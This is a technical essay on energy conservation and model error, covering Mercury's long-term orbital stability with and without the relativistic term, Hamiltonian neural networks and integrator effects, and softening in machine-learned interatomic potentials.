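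The proof fails when the model includes one more term, a slowly varying pull that comes mainly from the pattern of motion associated with Venus. Because this pull depends on time, the Hamiltonian is no longer constant. When its average rises to 1.17 times the initial value, Mercury can reach very high eccentricities. In the example that Batygin and colleagues computed, Mercury's orbit became unstable after about 5 billion years. Before that, the models with and without the extra term behaved chaotically in almost the same way, so a run of a few million years would not have shown which of them could become unstable.

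The strength of a coupling matters as well as its presence. When Batygin and colleagues weakened the term that couples eccentricity and tilt, most of the chaotic orbits became regular. All these models prescribe the other planets' motion and assume small eccentricities, so they are better for explaining how Mercury's orbit becomes unstable than for predicting when. Their estimate of the orbit's lifetime still agrees moderately well with simulations of the full equations.

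### The relativistic term in Mercury's motion

Newton's law gives a lone planet an elliptical orbit whose long axis always points the same way. General relativity adds a term to the Sun's pull that slowly turns the axis. The rate is

3GMn/(ac²(1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the length of the long axis, e the eccentricity and n the planet's average angular speed. For Mercury this comes to 0.43 arcseconds per year. The other planets turn Mercury's axis about twelve times as fast, so the fixed direction is a false conservation law only in a model with one planet. In a Newtonian model with all eight planets, the axis turns at the wrong rate.

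The extra term is only about a ten-millionth of Mercury's potential energy, but it matters because the long axis of Jupiter's orbit also turns slowly, at 4.26 arcseconds per year. When the axis of Mercury's orbit turns at a different rate, Jupiter's influence on the orbit's shape alternates in direction and largely averages out. If Mercury's rate falls to Jupiter's, the influence keeps the same direction for a long time and can raise Mercury's eccentricity. This is a resonance, like the one between the two blocks with equal wall springs. *Chaotic diffusion in the Solar System* (Laskar, 2008) reports that the rates differ by 1.33 arcseconds per year with the relativistic term and by 0.90 without it.

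*On the Dynamical Stability of the Solar System* (Batygin and Laughlin, 2008) uses the Newtonian energy function for the Sun and eight planets. It lists the effects this function omits, including relativity, tides, the Sun's loss of mass and passing stars. A 20-billion-year run with an 8-day step conserved energy to one part in ten million and showed no instability.

However, we can learn little about a chaotic system from one run. Laskar (2012) calculates in *Is the Solar System stable?* that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position grows to 150 million kilometres in 100 million years. Batygin and Laughlin therefore searched for unstable futures with a method Laskar had devised. They ran the system for up to 500 million years, made copies with the Earth shifted by 15 or 150 metres in several directions, and continued each copy. They then kept the copy in which Mercury's eccentricity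 rose highest and repeated the procedure. Mercury fell into the Sun after 1.26 billion years in one experiment and collided with Venus after 862 million years in the other.

Throughout both experiments, Batygin and Laughlin required the energy to stay constant to one part in 100 million and the angular momentum to one part in ten billion. They also recomputed the critical stretches with half-day steps and with a different integrator, and Mercury's eccentricity rose as before. They concluded that the instability was physical, not a numerical artefact.

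Batygin and Laughlin then added a relativistic term to the energy function, and the instabilities disappeared. Their earlier checks were sound but could only rule out integration error. The collisions followed correctly from Newton's equations, but they depended on the absence of the relativistic term. Batygin and Laughlin caution that relativity might only postpone an instability, because they added the term to a system that had already evolved towards instability without it.

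### Thousands of runs with and without relativity

Laskar had expected a Newtonian Solar System to be more stable than a relativistic one. In 2002, Ito and Tanikawa had published five Newtonian runs of about 4 to 5 billion years each, in which Mercury's eccentricity reached only about 0.35. Laskar's averaged equations gave the opposite result. Without relativity, Mercury's eccentricity reached 0.9 within 5 billion years in more than half of his runs.

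Laskar then ran ten Newtonian simulations of the full equations over 3 billion years with a symplectic integrator. The energy error was generally below one part in 100 billion, about 600 times smaller than in Ito and Tanikawa's runs, but Mercury's eccentricity still exceeded 0.8 in two of the ten. Statistics from his averaged equations gave about a one-in-a-thousand chance that the eccentricity would stay below 0.35 in all of five independent Newtonian runs. He did not find out why Mercury's eccentricity had stayed so low in the earlier runs.

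*Existence of collisional trajectories of Mercury, Mars and Venus with the Earth* (Laskar and Gastineau, 2009) later made a larger comparison. For the relativistic model, Laskar and Gastineau computed 2,501 futures, all compatible with what astronomers know about the planets' present positions. The table compares their results with those from Laskar's averaged equations. A run counts as unstable if Mercury's eccentricity exceeds 0.9 within 5 billion years. The figures for Laskar and Gastineau come from Brown and Rein's summary.

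| Study | Unstable with the relativistic term | Unstable without it |
|---|---|---|
| Laskar, averaged equations | 0.9% of 1,001 runs | 53% of 988 runs |
| Laskar and Gastineau, full equations | about 1% of 2,501 runs | about 60% of 201 runs |

Chance cannot explain the difference. The standard error is about 3.5 percentage points for the 60%, from 201 independent runs, and about 0.2 for the 1%, from 2,501 runs. The averaged and full equations also agree, which makes it unlikely that a numerical method caused the effect.

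In a rarer outcome, the disturbance in one of the relativistic runs spread from Mercury to Mars, and continuations from nearby states included collisions between the Earth and Venus. *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit despite chaotic behavior* (2015) points out that the energy error had exceeded two parts in 100 million before the inner Solar System broke up completely, and reasonably questions whether the integrator had resolved Mercury's close passes well enough. The Earth's orbit stayed stable for 5 billion years in all 1,600 of the paper's own solutions.

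Laskar also tested the resonance directly by giving the relativistic effect the wrong sign and twice its normal size. This slowed the precession of Mercury's orbit by 0.86 arcseconds per year and put the planet in resonance with Jupiter from the start. Mercury's eccentricity exceeded 0.7 in less than 4 million years.

### Fading out the relativistic term

In 1,280 simulations with the same starting positions, Brown and Rein reduced the strength of the term steadily from its full value to zero. The reduction took between 0.1 and 12.5 billion years, with a different duration in each run. Because the system is chaotic, these small differences were enough to send the runs along different paths. While the term fades, the energy function changes with time, so even a perfect integrator would not keep the energy exactly constant.

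The runs used WHCKL, a refined form of the Wisdom–Holman integrator with symplectic correctors, and a fixed step of about 3.317 days. Each run lasted 12.5 billion years or until a collision or escape. Of the 1,280 runs, 1,072 (83.8%) became unstable, each involving a collision or close encounter between Mercury and Venus. In 175 of the unstable runs, some of the relativistic term was still present. When the term faded quickly, about 60% of the runs became unstable within 5 billion years, as in Laskar and Gastineau's Newtonian runs. The overall figure of 83.8% is higher mainly because the runs were longer, and it is not an estimate for the real Solar System.

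Mercury starts closer to the resonance without relativity, but a simple model by Brown and Rein suggests that this explains only a small part of the instability. In the model, the rate at which Mercury's axis turns wanders at random, like a diffusing particle, and an orbit becomes unstable when this rate falls to Jupiter's. With relativity, the time scale of the wandering is 27.6 billion years. Moving only the starting point 0.43 arcseconds per year closer to Jupiter's rate makes about 4% of orbits unstable after 5 billion years, far short of 60%.

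To match the Newtonian runs, Brown and Rein had to shorten the time scale to 3.22 billion years, which makes the wandering almost nine times as fast. They concluded that the shift towards resonance does not explain the rise in instability by itself. Because they fitted the second time scale to Laskar and Gastineau's results, the agreement with those results is not an independent test. The 1,280 new runs are a better test. Brown and Rein assumed that the disturbance driving the wandering changes in proportion to the strength of the term, and they predicted the new results well without further fitting. They found no critical strength below which the Solar System suddenly becomes unstable.

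The model does not explain why the wandering is faster without relativity. It follows a single number, whereas the real system has many degrees of freedom. The result means that omitting a term can have a much larger effect than the change in the one frequency it obviously affects.

### What the ensembles compare

All these ensembles compare two models with each other, not with the planets' actual motion over the next 5 billion years, which nobody can observe. Astronomers prefer the relativistic model because it predicts the observed rate at which Mercury's orbit turns, while the Newtonian model predicts a rate that is too low.

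Laskar suggests that the high rate of instability in the Newtonian model indirectly provides further confirmation of relativity, because the real planets have survived for more than 4 billion years. The argument is valid but weak, because about 40% of the Newtonian runs also survive for 5 billion years, compared with 99% of the relativistic ones. If the same odds apply to the past, survival favours relativity by a factor of only about 2.5. Brown and Rein had hoped to use the planets' survival to constrain alternative theories of gravity, but found that stability changes too gradually as the relativistic term is weakened.

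The relativistic model also leaves out moons, asteroids, tides and the Sun's slight flattening. Brown and Rein justify this by how little these effects change the rate at which Mercury's orbit turns, which matters for stability. After relativity, the remaining contributions, such as the Sun's flattening, turn the orbit's long axis by only 0.00028 arcseconds per year, about 1,500 times less than relativity does.

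Even their relativistic term is a deliberate simplification. It turns the orbit's long axis at the correct rate but changes the planet's orbital period by a few parts in 100 million. For Mercury, the error adds up to something of the order of a hundred revolutions in a billion years. That would ruin a prediction of where Mercury is on a given day, but it hardly affects the chance of an instability, which depends on how fast the axes turn.

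## Energy functions learned from recorded motion

In the earlier examples, a person wrote down the energy function and could get a mass, a friction force or a coupling wrong. A neural network can instead learn the function from recordings of the motion. The modeler then does not have to list the masses and springs, but also cannot look them up in the finished model.

### How a Hamiltonian neural network works

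Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, proposed a design that most later work builds on. An ordinary network for this task takes a position q and a momentum p and outputs estimates of dq/dt and dp/dt. A Hamiltonian neural network (HNN) takes the same inputs but outputs a single number, H_θ(q, p), where θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Training repeats four steps:

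1. The computer evaluates H_θ at a recorded state.
2. It differentiates H_θ with respect to q and p by automatic differentiation, the technique that also trains ordinary networks.
3. Hamilton's equations turn these derivatives into predicted rates, dq/dt = ∂H_θ/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H_θ/∂q.
4. The computer adjusts θ to bring the predicted rates closer to the recorded ones.

The network never sees a measured energy. To predict a motion, an integrator follows the predicted rates from a starting state.

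Hamilton's equations keep any energy function constant, including H_θ with any weights, so training only changes which function the model conserves. Before training, the weights are random and the contours of H_θ are unrelated to the recorded motion, but a plot of H_θ against time is already flat.

The loss depends only on the derivatives of H_θ, so it leaves an additive constant undetermined. Greydanus and his co-authors write that the learned quantity differs from the total energy by a constant factor, which they consider acceptable because energy is relative. That reasoning holds for a constant offset but not for a factor, which would change the speed of the motion and increase the loss.

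The scale of the masses can still be wrong, because the momenta in the training data depend on the masses used to calculate them. Suppose an engineer records the position and velocity of the block of unit mass but calculates its momentum with a mass of 1.1. The best function an HNN can learn from these data is p²/2.2 + 1.1kq²/2. This function corresponds to the scaled Lagrangian from the section on wrong masses, so the free motion is right but every energy is 10% too high.

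### Five tests, one of them with friction

Greydanus and colleagues compared HNNs with ordinary networks on five tasks. Three used simulated positions and momenta: a frictionless spring, a frictionless pendulum, and two bodies orbiting each other. The fourth used images of a simulated pendulum, and the fifth used measurements of a real one. The test loss in the table measures the error in the predicted rates. The energy error is the mean squared difference between the true and predicted total energy over a longer prediction.

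| Task | Test loss, ordinary network | Test loss, HNN | Energy error, ordinary network | Energy error, HNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal spring | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.17 | 0.00038 |
| Ideal pendulum | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.042 | 0.025 |
| Real pendulum | 0.0022 | 0.0060 | 0.39 | 0.014 |
| Two bodies | 0.000030 | 0.0000028 | 0.063 | 0.000039 |
| Pendulum images | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.0093 | 0.00015 |

On the real pendulum, the HNN's test loss is 2.7 times the ordinary network's, but its energy error is 28 times smaller. The pendulum slowly loses energy to friction. An HNN cannot represent this loss, so it fits the rates of change less well. The ordinary network could represent it, but its small errors add up over a long prediction. Over the period tested, a constant energy was closer to the pendulum's true energy than the ordinary network's prediction was.

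The test covered only a short stretch of motion, the last fifth of a single recording whose first four fifths were used for training. In a long enough recording, the real pendulum would come to rest, while the one simulated by the Hamiltonian neural network (HNN) would still be swinging. Greydanus and his co-authors call this a fundamental limitation because an HNN assumes that a conserved quantity exists, so friction needs a separate model.

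Another experiment used three bodies attracting one another, whose motion is chaotic. The HNN's energy error was about 2,600 times smaller than the ordinary network's, at 0.042 against 110. Its test loss was no better, at 0.49 against 0.38, and both figures varied so much between runs that the difference means little. The paper reports that neither network modelled the motion accurately, so judging by energy alone would have greatly overstated the HNN's success.

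### What an HNN learns from a damped oscillator

A short calculation shows what happens to the friction. In units where the block's mass and stiffness are both 1, a damped oscillator obeys dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q − cp. Suppose the recorded states are spread evenly around each circle in the (q, p) plane. The energy function with the smallest mean squared error in the rates is then

H = (p² + q²)/2 + cqp/2,

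which gives dq/dt = p + cq/2 and dp/dt = −q − cp/2. Half of the friction remains in the second equation, and an equal and opposite term in the first pushes the block outwards. The two effects cancel over each swing. This is also the kind of energy function that made the learned friction ambiguous in the work of Sosanya and Greydanus.

The block from the section on friction, with a friction coefficient of 0.2 kg/s and a frequency of 10 rad/s, has c = 0.02 in these units. The error in the rates is then only 1% of their size, so noise in the recordings could easily hide it. The learned oscillator has exactly the damped frequency, √(1 − c²/4), so its period would match the block's perfectly. However, it does not reproduce the decay of the block's swings.

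In *MC-LSTM*, Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021) trained an HNN on a simulated pendulum with friction and found that it could not model the loss of energy. Their network also has conservation built in, but includes an outlet through which the conserved quantity can leave. Without friction, the two designs were about equally accurate, with theirs doing better on 11 of 24 data sets.

### A factor of two in the pendulum's energy

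For the ideal pendulum, Greydanus and colleagues print the energy

H = 2mgl(1 − cos q) + l²p²/(2m),

where q is the angle from hanging, m the mass, l the length and g the acceleration of gravity. The textbook formula has mgl in the first term and p²/(2ml²) in the second. They set m = l = 1, which removes the discrepancy in the second term, but the potential energy is still twice the textbook value. With their choice of g = 3, the pendulum swings like a textbook one with g = 6.

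Hoedt and colleagues note that the published HNN program uses g = 6 and m = 0.5. With these values and l = 1, the textbook formula is 3(1 − cos q) + p², while the printed formula is 6(1 − cos q) + p²/2. Both lead to d²q/dt² = −6 sin q, so a free pendulum released at a given angle moves the same way under either. The printed formula corresponds to a Lagrangian twice as large, with twice the energy and momentum.

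Greydanus and his co-authors chose starting states with energies between 1.3 and 2.3. An energy of 2.3 means a swing of 52 degrees under the printed formula and 76 degrees under the program's values. Anyone who repeats the experiment with the printed formula and the same energies will therefore get training data that extend less far into the large swings, which are harder to predict.

No conservation check could detect the extra factor. The factor does not invalidate the comparison between networks, since the formula defines the system that both have to learn. In a model of a real pendulum it would be a serious error, because the modelled pendulum would swing 41% too fast. The printed energy for the two bodies contains a more obvious mistake. Its interaction term is positive and falls with distance, so the bodies would repel each other, but the paper describes nearly circular orbits.

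### Which part of the design improves the predictions

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, investigated why HNNs predict long motions better than ordinary networks. They compared HNNs with neural ODEs, which output the rates of change directly and have no energy function. They used simulated frictionless pendulums with several links. Some had rigid links, described by angles, and others had springs, described by Cartesian coordinates. Each prediction ran 20 times as long as the training trajectories.

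The Hamiltonian neural networks (HNNs) predicted motion better overall than the neural ODEs. But when an HNN and a neural ODE had equally large trajectory errors, they violated conservation of the true energy by about the same amount. Across systems and training runs, the size of the trajectory error predicted the energy violation, and the type of network made little difference.

The algebra explains why conserving H_θ need not conserve the true energy H. Let E = H_θ − H be the gap between the two functions. Along a path that keeps H_θ constant, the true energy changes by

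H(end) − H(start) = E(start) − E(end).

If the gap never varied by more than a small amount, the energy error would stay small forever. Training makes the derivatives of H_θ and H agree, however, and Gruver and his co-authors point out that small differences in the derivatives can add up to a large difference between the functions. For any network whose rates are wrong by less than δ, with or without an energy function, they prove only that

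|H(end) − H(start)| < Tδ·max‖∇H‖,

where T is the length of the prediction. This limit grows in proportion to T, and in their experiments the energy errors of both kinds of network grew roughly in that way.

However, an HNN's energy error stays limited over time if the path remains in a region where the learned energy's derivatives are accurate enough. If their error is below δ throughout the region, and a straight line of length at most D within the region connects any two of its points, the gap between the learned and true energies can vary by at most δD. A neural ODE has no such limit. The condition is hard to check because training compares the derivatives only at recorded states, and a long prediction may pass between or beyond them. It is easiest to meet when the region is small and the recordings fill it densely.

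Gruver and colleagues tested the symplectic property separately by adding a penalty that pushed a neural ODE's equations towards Hamiltonian form. Even at the best strength, the penalty helped negligibly. In some systems, the networks that came closest to Hamiltonian form predicted the motion worse.

The HNNs benefited from a much simpler assumption. A mechanical HNN usually splits its energy into a kinetic part, pᵀM⁻¹p/2, and a potential part that depends only on position. This split fixes the relation between velocity and momentum and lets forces change only the momentum. Gruver and his co-authors gave the neural ODE the corresponding structure by setting dq/dt equal to the velocity and having the network learn only the acceleration. This change removed most of the HNNs' advantage.

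The rest of the advantage appeared in systems described by angles. For a chain of rigid links, the formula for the accelerations has many more terms than the formula for the energy, and a network learns the shorter formula more easily. In Cartesian coordinates the two formulas are about equally complicated, and the HNN was no better than the modified neural ODE. However, the plain neural ODE beat both of them on a pendulum among magnets and on a rotor.

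With drag added, HNNs without a drag term fitted the data poorly. The modified neural ODE nearly matched SymODEN, the design by Zhong and colleagues that includes damping, and used far fewer parameters. Elsewhere the paper says that HNNs fit pendulums with drag "with little difficulty", which can only be true of versions with a drag term.

### A bounded energy error on a single pendulum

A more recent experiment found a clear difference in energy conservation. In *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics*, Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe (2026) trained an HNN and an ordinary network of almost the same size on identical data from a frictionless pendulum. They ran both with the same fourth-order Runge–Kutta integrator and repeated the training from five random starting points; the table gives the averages. The period of small swings is 2π in their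 units, so the longest predictions cover about 16 swings.

| Length of prediction | Trajectory error, ordinary network | Trajectory error, HNN | Largest energy drift, ordinary network | Largest energy drift, HNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00000031 | 0.00000014 | 0.00028 | 0.00015 |
| 10 | 0.0000028 | 0.0000023 | 0.00099 | 0.00022 |
| 100 | 0.0035 | 0.00022 | 0.0091 | 0.00022 |

The ordinary network's energy error kept growing, but the HNN's levelled off by time 5 and was 42 times smaller than the ordinary network's at time 100. The row for time 10 is the most relevant to the claim by Gruver and his co-authors, because the HNN's energy drift is 4.6 times smaller there even though the two trajectory errors are nearly equal. The HNN's error clearly levelled off, but the ratio of 4.6 is uncertain because the ordinary network's drift varied widely between training runs.

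The formula for the gap E accounts for this drift. On a grid of positions and momenta between −1 and 1, the learned energy differed from the true one by at most 0.0002, apart from the free constant. The true energy can therefore change by at most 0.0004 along a path inside that square, and the average measured drift was about half that. Kemunto and her co-authors caution that the similar sizes of the two errors do not prove that one causes the other. But the relation is exact for a path that conserves H_θ, and the integrator's energy error was far too small to matter.

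The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. A single pendulum moves on closed curves in a small region of a plane, and the 70 training trajectories covered that region densely. Gruver and his co-authors studied larger systems, in which predictions can more easily reach states unlike any in the training data. They also asked whether an HNN conserves energy better than another network with the same trajectory error, whereas the headline ratio of 42 comes from two networks with different trajectory errors.

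The HNN's predicted position became less accurate over time even though its energy error stayed bounded. Between times 2 and 100, its mean squared trajectory error grew about 1,560-fold, while its energy drift hardly changed. The typical error, which is the square root of the mean squared error, grew about 39-fold while the time grew 50-fold. This growth is consistent with a slightly wrong frequency, the same kind of error that the midpoint rule makes on the spring.

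Kemunto and colleagues then repeated the comparison for a body orbiting a fixed centre in three dimensions. After about one and a half orbits, the HNN's energy drift was 0.042, one-eighth of the ordinary network's. But this is a large error, about a tenth the size of the energy of a circular orbit of average starting size, which is −0.43. The drift was still rising, from 0.009 at time 1 to 0.035 at time 5 and 0.042 at time 10. The angular momentum, which neither network was built to conserve, drifted by 0.18, about a sixth of its value.

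The HNN's advantage also depends on the amount of data. With only 8 pendulum trajectories, its error in the rates was twice the ordinary network's, but with 16 or more, its error was about 3 to 5 times smaller than the ordinary network's.

### Integrator error in the learned energy

Recordings usually list states at regular intervals h and contain no rates of change. One method estimates the rate at each state by subtracting the previous state from the next and dividing by 2h. Another method trains through an integrator. The computer takes a step with the current H_θ, compares the result with the next recorded state and adjusts the weights. Both methods introduce a numerical error into the learned function.

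The oscillator with frequency ω shows how large this error can be, even with perfect recordings and a network that can represent any function. The implicit midpoint rule makes the oscillator too slow, so a network trained through it learns one that is too fast to compensate. The learned energy is the true energy multiplied by (2/(hω))·tan(hω/2). If the rates are estimated from differences instead, the factor is sin(hω)/(hω), which is less than 1.

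| How the network learns | Learned energy at hω = 0.1 | Learned energy at hω = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rates estimated from differences | 0.17% too low | 16% too low |
| Training through the midpoint rule | 0.083% too high | 9.3% too high |
| The same, after one correction | 0.0001% too low | 1.6% too low |

With the same rule and step, the function in the second row reproduces the recorded motion exactly. But at hω = 1, or about six steps per period, a more accurate integrator would make the oscillator run 9.3% too fast. Shortening the step would also make the prediction worse.

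The correction in the last row comes from backward error analysis, the method that yields the modified Hamiltonian. An integrator applied to the learned function H_θ follows that function's modified Hamiltonian. After successful training, this is the true energy function. For the midpoint rule, one can therefore calculate an estimate of the true energy from

H ≈ H_θ − (h²/24) fᵀ(∇²H_θ)f,

where f is the vector of rates that H_θ predicts and ∇²H_θ the matrix of its second derivatives. The remaining error is of order h⁴.

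Offen and Ober-Blöbaum (2021) use the effect deliberately in *Symplectic integration of learned Hamiltonian systems*. They learn the function that makes a chosen integrator exact at a chosen step size, then correct it if they need the physical energy. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a smooth function to data, instead of a neural network.

Their hardest test is the Hénon–Heiles system, a simple model of a star's motion in a galaxy. With their settings, the star can escape only if its energy exceeds 0.2604, and they started it less than a millionth below that value. They first ran a first-order symplectic integrator with the exact energy function and a step of 0.1. The computed energy varied over a range of about 0.03, and the star wrongly escaped. With the learned function and the same integrator and step, the energy stayed within a range of 0.00002, and the star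 remained bound until the run ended at time 50,000. Conserving energy equally well with the exact function would have required a step at least 10,000 times smaller.

So a function that differs from the true energy can give the better prediction, as long as the step stays the same. Offen and Ober-Blöbaum acknowledge that the result is not quite a guarantee, because even the narrow band is wider than the gap between the star's energy and the escape energy. They also trained on nearly exact simulated data, and real measurements would add noise.

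The method requires a symplectic integrator. Offen and Ober-Blöbaum note that no energy function can compensate for the error of other integrators. For example, Euler's rule enlarges areas in phase space at every step when applied to any oscillator, while the real motion preserves them. An HNN trained through Euler's rule can therefore only learn an energy function that approximately fits the data.

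Using a method described as symplectic is not enough either. Leapfrog is symplectic if the energy splits into a part that depends on momentum and a part that depends on position, but a general HNN does not guarantee this split. When Kemunto and colleagues ran one of their trained pendulum HNNs with leapfrog, its energy drift at time 100 was 2.7 times as large as with the Runge–Kutta method, which is not symplectic. Two remedies are to build the split into the network or to use the midpoint rule, which is symplectic for any energy function.

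Choudhary, Kungurtsev and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Symplectic Neural Networks for learning Non-Separable Hamiltonians*, training HNNs through the midpoint rule on noisy trajectories. They report that the correction from backward error analysis brought the learned energy closer to the true one. They also compared the two energy functions directly over a range of states, including states outside the training data, which few earlier studies had done.

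This comparison revealed an error that the correction cannot remove. For two bodies attracting each other by gravity, the training loss fell to about 0.0000001, but the learned energy was wrong by about 0.1 over most of the plotted states and by about 1 where the bodies were close together. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the errors at close range to sparse data, because the forces there change too quickly for the recorded steps to capture. They conclude that short stretches of motion only weakly constrain the energy function as a whole. The loss measures how well the network continues the recorded motion over a step or two, so it can be small even when the learned energy is far off for states that rarely appear in the recordings.

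### Learned models for robot control

Some robot controllers learn a model of the robot's motion and try out actions in the model before taking them. Such a model must account for motors that add energy and feet that strike the ground. Gruver and colleagues tested HNNs as models of simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They first trained a controller for each robot so that the recordings would contain purposeful movements. They then trained the networks on 40,000 two-step snippets and tested their predictions 200 steps ahead.

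The HNNs did worse than plain neural ODEs on every robot. According to Gruver and his co-authors, the assumption of Hamiltonian motion made it hard to fit even the training data. All the networks used Euler's rule, with eight small steps for each step of the recording. This also puts an HNN at a disadvantage, though probably a minor one compared with the disadvantage caused by motors and impacts.

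The neural ODE that learned only the acceleration gave the best predictions. It is not constrained to conserve energy, so it can represent a foot that loses energy on landing, but it can also create energy that no motor supplied. Because it has no energy function, an engineer needs a separate model of the robot's energy to check its power balance.

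## Energy-conserving force models of molecules and materials

Researchers who simulate molecules and materials also train networks to output an energy, but they train them mostly on calculated energies and forces instead of recorded motion. They know the atomic masses very precisely, so the network only has to learn the potential energy.

### How molecular dynamics works

In molecular dynamics, a computer follows every atom in a small piece of matter. An interatomic potential V gives the energy of the atoms from their positions, and the force on atom j is its negative gradient,

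f_j = −∂V/∂r_j,

where r_j is the atom's position. The usual integrator is the symplectic leapfrog method, here called velocity Verlet, with a step of about one femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds).

The total energy stays within a narrow band whether or not V is accurate, as long as V is smooth and the time step is short enough. Halving V everywhere would make the atoms vibrate 29% too slowly, but the energy would be even steadier because slower vibrations are easier to integrate.

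Most learned potentials imitate density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical method that calculates a material's energy from its electron density. Wu, Wan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* that the computing time for DFT typically grows with the cube of the number of electrons. This often limits simulations to hundreds of atoms and tens of picoseconds. A trained network is much faster, and "universal" potentials cover most of the periodic table.

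A learned potential can differ from DFT, and DFT can differ from nature. Wu and colleagues point out that more training data can reduce only the first error. Most of the tests below measure only that error.

### Softening

In *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested the universal potentials M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0 on 1,000 crystals absent from the training data. They simulated each crystal at 1,000 K to move the atoms away from their resting positions, then calculated the forces in ten snapshots of each crystal with both DFT and the potentials.

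The softening scale is the slope of a straight line fitted to a plot of the predicted forces against the DFT forces. A slope of 1 means the potential has no systematic error in force strength, and a slope below 1 means its forces are too weak. For each of the three potentials, the slope was below 1 in more than 90% of the crystals.

For one lithium compound, CHGNet's softening scale was 0.859. If a potential were 0.859 times its correct value everywhere, the atoms would vibrate at √0.859 = 0.927 times the correct frequency, or about 7% too slowly. Unlike a wrong overall scale in a Lagrangian, softening changes the free motion, because the masses stay correct.

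A softened potential also makes a material behave as if it were hotter than the simulated temperature. At temperature T, the probability of an arrangement of atoms is proportional to exp(−V/(k_B T)), where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Multiplying V by 0.859 has the same effect on this probability as dividing T by 0.859, so a simulation at 300 K would sample arrangements with the probabilities that the correct potential gives at 349 K. The energy check would not reveal any of this. For vibrations like those of a spring, leapfrog's relative energy error is proportional to the stiffness, so it would be 14% smaller than with the correct potential.

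Deng and colleagues found the same bias in measured properties. The potentials underestimated the highest vibration frequency in more than 90% of 229 materials. They also underestimated most migration barriers, which are the energies an ion needs to move from one site in a crystal to the next. On 470 paths for magnesium ions, the mean error was 0.30 eV for MACE-MP-0, 0.39 eV for CHGNet and 0.49 eV for M3GNet.

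Deng and colleagues attribute the softening to the training data, which came mainly from DFT calculations that let atoms settle into a stable arrangement. Most of the examples therefore lie near an energy minimum, where forces are small, and few cover the steep parts of the energy surface that an ion crosses as it moves between sites.

Deng and colleagues corrected CHGNet for the lithium compound by multiplying its energy, and therefore every force, by a single number fitted to one DFT snapshot. The softening scale rose from 0.859 to 0.965, and the mean force error fell by 13%, from 0.190 to 0.166 eV/Å. Retraining all the weights on ten snapshots reduced the error to 0.125 eV/Å. The test snapshots came from a simulation of the same compound, so the experiment does not show that the correction would work for other materials.

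### Newer potentials and datasets

*Evaluation of Foundational Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials for Migration Barrier Predictions* (Bheemaguli, Xiao and Sai Gautam, 2025) later compared migration barriers from five potentials, including two newer ones, with DFT values for 574 paths in battery materials.

| Potential | Mean error, Deng and colleagues | Mean error, Bheemaguli and colleagues | Bias in the later test |
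|---|---|---|---|
| M3GNet | 0.49 eV | 0.349 eV | too low |
| CHGNet | 0.39 eV | 0.343 eV | too low |
| MACE-MP-0 | 0.30 eV | 0.310 eV | none clear |
| SevenNet | not tested | 0.344 eV | none clear |
| Orb-v3 | not tested | 0.336 eV | none clear |

SevenNet and Orb-v3 had no clear bias, but their mean errors were hardly smaller than CHGNet's. Bheemaguli and colleagues note that an error of 0.06 eV changes an ion's diffusion rate at room temperature about tenfold, and that DFT barriers themselves are uncertain by about that much. Without 17 paths on which all five potentials failed badly, the mean errors fell to between 0.24 and 0.29 eV.

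MACE-MP-0, which was trained on the older data, underestimated barriers in the first test but not in the second. The two studies used different paths and methods, so newer data cannot fully explain the absence of this bias in the second test.

Predictions of vibration frequencies have improved more clearly. In *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025) report that the mean error in a material's highest frequency, expressed as a temperature, was 89 K for CHGNet and 21 K for their own potential, eSEN, trained on the same data. The error was 7 K for versions trained on OMat24, a newer dataset with many atomic arrangements far from equilibrium, but 15 K after further training on older data. Fu and colleagues attribute this difference to softening in the older data but caution that the datasets use different DFT settings.

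Nong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Underprediction from Symmetry in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials*, dispute the explanation by Deng and colleagues. They tested nine potentials, some trained on OMat24, on more than 150,000 crystals. Most of the potentials predicted energies well for atoms in the positions found by DFT. When the potentials then moved the atoms to minimize the predicted energy, the predictions became too low, and the crystals looked more stable than they are. For eSEN, the mean error in a standard measure of stability rose from 13 to 57 meV per atom.

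Nong and colleagues link the errors to crystal symmetry, because the errors were largest in crystals whose atoms can move in many independent ways. A simpler mechanism may also contribute. Energy minimization moves atoms to wherever the model's energy is lower, so it favours positions where the model underestimates the energy, and more freedom of movement makes more of these positions reachable. The result also concerns settled crystals, whereas the softening scale concerns forces far from equilibrium, so both studies may be right about what they measured.

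In the most recent test, Du, Lv and colleagues (2026) strained crystals by up to 10%. They reported in *Understanding compression-extension error asymmetry in universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* that all eleven of their potentials had larger force errors when a crystal was compressed than when it was stretched. At 10% strain in all three directions, the errors under compression were 2.1 times those under stretching in one collection of materials and 3.3 times in another. Much of the difference arises because compression produces larger forces. Relative to the forces, the errors typically became smaller between 1% and 10% strain. The test measured the size of the errors, not whether the forces were too weak, so it cannot establish whether softening has disappeared.

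The newer potentials have greatly reduced the errors in vibration frequencies, and in one large test they showed no clear bias in barriers. But they can still be far off for an individual material.

### Searching for materials with low barriers

Battery researchers now use learned potentials to search large collections of solids for ones through which ions move quickly. *MatOS* (2026) reports an automated search that narrowed 30,364,908 candidate structures to 97. *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026) describes another that narrowed 700,000 lithium-containing crystals to about 130. The review warns that the most dangerous failure in such work is "false screening confidence".

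The rate of diffusion depends exponentially on the barrier E_m:

D = D₀ exp(−E_m/(k_B T)),

where D₀ is a constant for each material. If a potential underestimated every barrier by 14%, it would still rank the barriers correctly. But a search that accepts barriers below 0.50 eV would also accept real barriers of up to 0.58 eV, which slow diffusion at room temperature by a factor of 24 compared with 0.50 eV.

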